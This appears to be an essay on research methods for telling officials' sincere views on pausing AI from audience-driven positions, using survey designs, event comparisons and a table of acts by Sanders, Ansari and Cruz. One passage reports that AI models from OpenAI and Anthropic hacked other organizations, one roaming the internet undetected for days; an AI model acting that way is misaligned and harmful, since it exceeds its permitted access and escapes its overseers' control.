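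For AI, a researcher could compare members' speeches and sponsorships before and after they announce their retirement, and do the same for colleagues who are staying. The second group is needed because AI changes quickly, and a member who becomes more worried in her last year might have done so anyway. In 2025, Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the clause against state AI laws, just after announcing his retirement. That fits the theory, but one vote can't show a change without comparable earlier votes.

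Unelected politicians still have audiences to consider. In *Superintelligent AI*, Hunt (2026), speaking in the unelected House of Lords, called for an international moratorium before an audience that included ministers, fellow peers and the campaigners supporting him. But he also stressed that he was "no Luddite", congratulated his own party's government on a plan to bring AI experts into public services, and said he understood why ministers did not want to seem to be overregulating.

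### Private and public answers to the same question

A more direct test would be to ask officials the same question twice, once in confidence and once for publication under their names, such as whether they would support a two-year pause on training more capable AI models if China agreed to one. Any systematic difference between the two sets of answers should come from the audience, because the wording would be identical.

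If 108 MPs answered a question both in private and in public, 20 might say yes only in private and five only in public. Private support would then be 14 percentage points higher than public support, with a margin of error of about 9 points. But MPs might remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Asking a random half in private and the other half in public would avoid this, but the margin would rise to about 19 points.

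Asking half the MPs in public and the other half in private would also miss pressures that cancel out. If 20 MPs publicly hid their support for a pause and another 20 hid their opposition, total support would be the same in private as in public. Researchers would have to ask the same MPs in both settings to discover that 40 had changed their answers.

Treating the private answers as beliefs requires assuming that officials trust the promise of confidentiality and aren't trying to influence the researcher. The switching could also be noise from officials with no settled view. Asking another group the private question twice would show how many people switch when the audience stays the same.

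Party whips, whose job is to get members to vote with their party, already collect similar information by asking members before an important vote how they plan to vote. Clinton notes that political scientists have used these counts to help identify party pressure. A member who tells the whip she is opposed and later votes yes may have given in to pressure, but she may also have been persuaded, or have exaggerated her doubts to get something in return. Members may also be less candid with a whip than with someone who has no stake in the vote.

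### Before and after the hacks of July 2026

Many officials' behavior can change at once after a sudden event, such as the news in July 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other organizations. Casar and colleagues told the Speaker that OpenAI's model had reportedly roamed the internet undetected for days, and that Anthropic had failed to notice its models' attacks for months. They asked what regulation would prevent this from happening again.

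A researcher could score each official's statements on slowing AI in the months before and after news of the hacks. But a rise in the scores might not reflect a change of belief, because the hacks probably also changed the political rewards for sounding worried. Voters saw the same news, an election was less than four months away, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

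Comparing senators who faced the voters that November with senators whose terms ran until 2029 or 2031 would help a little in separating changes of belief from electoral pressure. Suppose statements by the first group move 4 points toward restraint and statements by the second move 2. If the hacks changed both groups' beliefs equally, the extra 2 points would be due to the approaching election. The other 2 could reflect changed beliefs, pressures on both groups such as the wishes of party leaders, or a mix of these. Senators with years left in their terms might also face electoral pressure if they are preparing to run for president.

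Confidential surveys would be better evidence than speeches because officials would face much less pressure from voters when answering. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues finished their survey of national security practitioners just before the news broke. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how each person's answers had changed. The researchers would need to add a question about slowing development, and there would be no earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

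When news breaks during a survey, researchers can make a quicker comparison, between people who answered before the news and people who answered after it. The two groups must be otherwise alike. After a frightening hack, worried officials may be the first to open a questionnaire about AI, which would make the shift in opinion look larger than it was.

### Three legislators over time

The public record is already long enough to try a rough version of this approach on individual members of Congress. The table covers Bernie Sanders (an independent who caucuses with the Democrats), Yassamin Ansari (a Democrat), and Ted Cruz (a Republican).

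| Legislator | Date | Act | Support for restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 1 July 2025 | Voted to remove the clause against state AI laws | No |
| Sanders | Late 2025 | Backed a moratorium on data centers | Indirect |
| Sanders | 25 March 2026 | Introduced a data center moratorium bill alone | Indirect |
| Sanders | 23 September 2026 | Introduced the bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Yes |
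| Sanders | 2 December 2026 | Called for a pause in a Senate speech | Yes |
| Ansari | April 2026 | Raised AI's energy use and role in the war with Iran at a roundtable | No |
| Ansari | 10 August 2026 | Signed the letter asking for hearings | No |
| Ansari | 24 September 2026 | Backed the House version of Sanders's bill | Yes |
| Ansari | November 2026 | Said after the election that it should top the Democrats' agenda | Yes |
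| Cruz | June 2025 | Led the effort to block state AI laws | No |
| Cruz | 1 July 2025 | Voted to remove the clause he had championed | No |
| Cruz | September 2026 | Called AI "scary stuff" on television and sought a bill on testing models | No |

Sanders's record is the most consistent. He supported limits on data centers months before the hacks, when most Democrats who were asked about the idea rejected it, so neither the hacks nor the idea's later popularity can explain why he started. His position then became stronger as it became more popular. This pattern suggests a durable commitment to restraining the industry, whether out of fear of superintelligence or distrust of large companies. However, his supporters may have welcomed the position throughout, so the record doesn't clearly show what he would do if they disapproved.

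Ansari's public position changed more. Her known statements in April were about particular harms, but in September she backed a pause. The letter she signed in between described the hacks at length. The news may have made her more alarmed, or she may have already wanted a pause and been waiting for a suitable bill, since the Sanders-Casar bill did not exist in April. She may also have seen a political advantage, because a poll showing strong support for the proposal came out two weeks before she backed it. Her April statements may simply reflect the subject of the roundtable.

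Cruz's record shows why speeches and votes need to be read together. On 1 July 2025 he voted the same way as Sanders, but on a clause that was already certain to fail. His later remark on television is better evidence that he was worried, because it went against the president's line. It was not clearly a political risk, though, since many Republican voters were worried too. Nothing in the table suggests that he wanted to slow AI development, and a federal testing bill is compatible with his earlier efforts to limit state laws.

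These twelve acts were chosen from the public record as illustrations and are not a systematic sample. A proper study would collect every statement, signature and refusal by each member, and have coders score them without knowing the member's name or party. It would also need some evidence from private settings, because all twelve acts had a public audience.

None of the main surveys of officials on AI follows individuals across settings to measure their support for slowing development, and it is not clear that anyone has published such a study. Parinandi and colleagues used a similar method to estimate how party and ideology affected state legislators' votes on AI, but they relied on general ideology scores instead of legislators' own views on AI, and the bills were not about restraint. Hatz and colleagues drew a new sample each year, so they did not follow the same people over time.

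Jacobson and colleagues could probably have compared state legislators' confidential answers with their later votes on AI, but they received only about three replies per state, so they would have had very few votes to compare on any one bill.
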